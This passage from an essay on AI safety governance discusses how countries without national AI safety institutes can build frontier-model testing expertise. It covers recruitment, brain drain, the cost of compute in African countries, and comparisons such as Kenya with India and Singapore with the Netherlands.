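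Someone who does well in such a competition is a promising recruit for a testing team, because UK AISI's early cyber tests used similar puzzles. They would still have to learn how to test an AI agent and interpret the result. Britain's free software and the network's guide to automated testing cover part of this. Singapore's red-teaming challenge offered direct practice, which probably helps more than further lectures.

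China offers a forum too. Qiao and colleagues call for cooperation that would make evaluation tools, standard methods and public case studies available to more countries. Their contributors include a Brazilian university researcher, a member of Sri Lanka's cyber response team and someone from Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments. The forum gives a Sri Lankan specialist a way into an international discussion that the network of institutes does not provide. It would be more useful if the tools also became available and some of them measured the same dangers as the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests.

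Some African governments want to rely less on outsiders. Omelo reports in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* that Eswatini launched a standards centre in 2026 to help businesses across Africa adopt AI responsibly and "reduce dependence on external assessments". Such a centre could realistically check whether a bank's chatbot treats customers fairly, but counting it as an institute for frontier risk would be a mistake, at least until it tests a frontier model.

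### Where the experts go

A country without an institute has no obvious government job for a specialist in dangerous-capability testing. That person might naturally leave for London, San Francisco or a company, and each departure would make it harder to staff an institute later.

There is little evidence on whether countries without an institute lose their experts to other countries. The best-documented moves are between places that already have testing bodies, such as those of AI Office staff to UK AISI. Having an institute evidently doesn't stop experts from leaving for companies either. Lusige reports that the people Thigo met at Anthropic included Elizabeth Kelly, who had led the American institute. Nobody seems to have counted how many Dutch, Kenyan or Brazilian researchers now test models abroad.

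UK AISI's openness to foreign staff and the salaries at frontier companies give experts reasons to emigrate, but we can't tell how much a national institute would affect emigration. An institute that pays ordinary public salaries, as Germany's would under current law, might train people for two years and then lose them.

Emigration also has benefits that don't show up in a count of people who leave. A Kenyan engineer at UK AISI learns things that no job in Nairobi could teach, and may return or at least advise former colleagues from abroad. To measure the loss, someone would have to follow graduates of the relevant university courses for several years and compare countries before and after they founded an institute.

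### Separating the effect of having no institute from poverty

Kenya has less expertise in testing frontier models than Britain, but the lack of an institute may not be the cause, since Kenya is also much poorer and has a small AI sector. According to the International Science Council (2026), most of that sector applies existing tools to practical problems in fields such as health and farming, and research into new methods is only beginning. A new institute in Nairobi would have to compete for the few suitable people.

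Brookings' *Is open access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries* reports that one A100, an Nvidia chip used for AI, costs 75% of a year's economic output per person in Kenya, 69% in Senegal and 22% in South Africa. Sub-Saharan African countries average 87 blackouts a year, and in 2022 only about half of the region's people had electricity.

These figures matter less for a government's tests than for students and small companies. A state of 50 million people can buy a few chips, or rent them abroad, where the electricity supply is reliable. Ten attempts at The Last Ones with an open-weight model would cost less than $500. Students and small companies can't afford to experiment, so poverty limits testing mainly by reducing the number of people who learn to do it.

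Opoku disagrees about the role of money, arguing that the gap between Kenya and most other African countries comes from differences in coordination and measurement, not resources. This is convincing for diplomacy, since appointing a capable envoy costs little and Kenya gained a great deal from it. However, Opoku runs an index that measures AI governance, and so has a reason to stress measurement. The argument also doesn't apply to testing, where Kenya does not yet have a team despite its excellent coordination.

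The earlier worked example helps to show when an institute is worth having in a poor country. There, a small team of interpreters cost 4 and raised the share of useful knowledge that a country could absorb from 0.3 to 0.8. If knowing the risk is worth *V* to the country, the team pays for itself when

(0.8 − 0.3)*V* > 4

so *V* must be above 8. In the original example it was 40, and the choice was easy. A country with few computerised services, or with no money to act on a warning, might have a *V* of 5 and do better to spend the 4 on basic cybersecurity. Kenya, where much of the economy depends on mobile payments, is probably well above the threshold. These are invented units, but they explain why the same advice doesn't suit every country without an institute.

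Comparing countries of similar wealth makes the effect of an institute somewhat easier to see. Singapore, Ireland and the Netherlands are all rich, and none of their governments is known to have had access to Mythos Preview in the weeks after its launch. Only Singapore had an institute. All three relied on published evidence, and Singapore's government gave the fullest account of its response. The difference is modest, and Singapore's strong cybersecurity agency could account for most of it.

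Among lower-middle-income countries, the natural comparison for Kenya is India, which has an institute. But that institute isn't known to test AI models for dangerous abilities, and India also has a far larger software industry than Kenya. If India's government understands frontier risk better than Kenya's does, the software industry is at least as likely as the institute to be the reason.

A government can test AI models without founding an institute, and Australia is the best example. Before it had an institute, its science agency was already running hacking tests with the network's members. Australia had wealth, strong research and partners willing to share a test plan. The Netherlands and Italy also have wealth and strong research and could probably have done the same, so the missing step is most likely a decision to assign the work to somebody. The same decision would achieve much less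 in Rwanda, because few people there could do the work.
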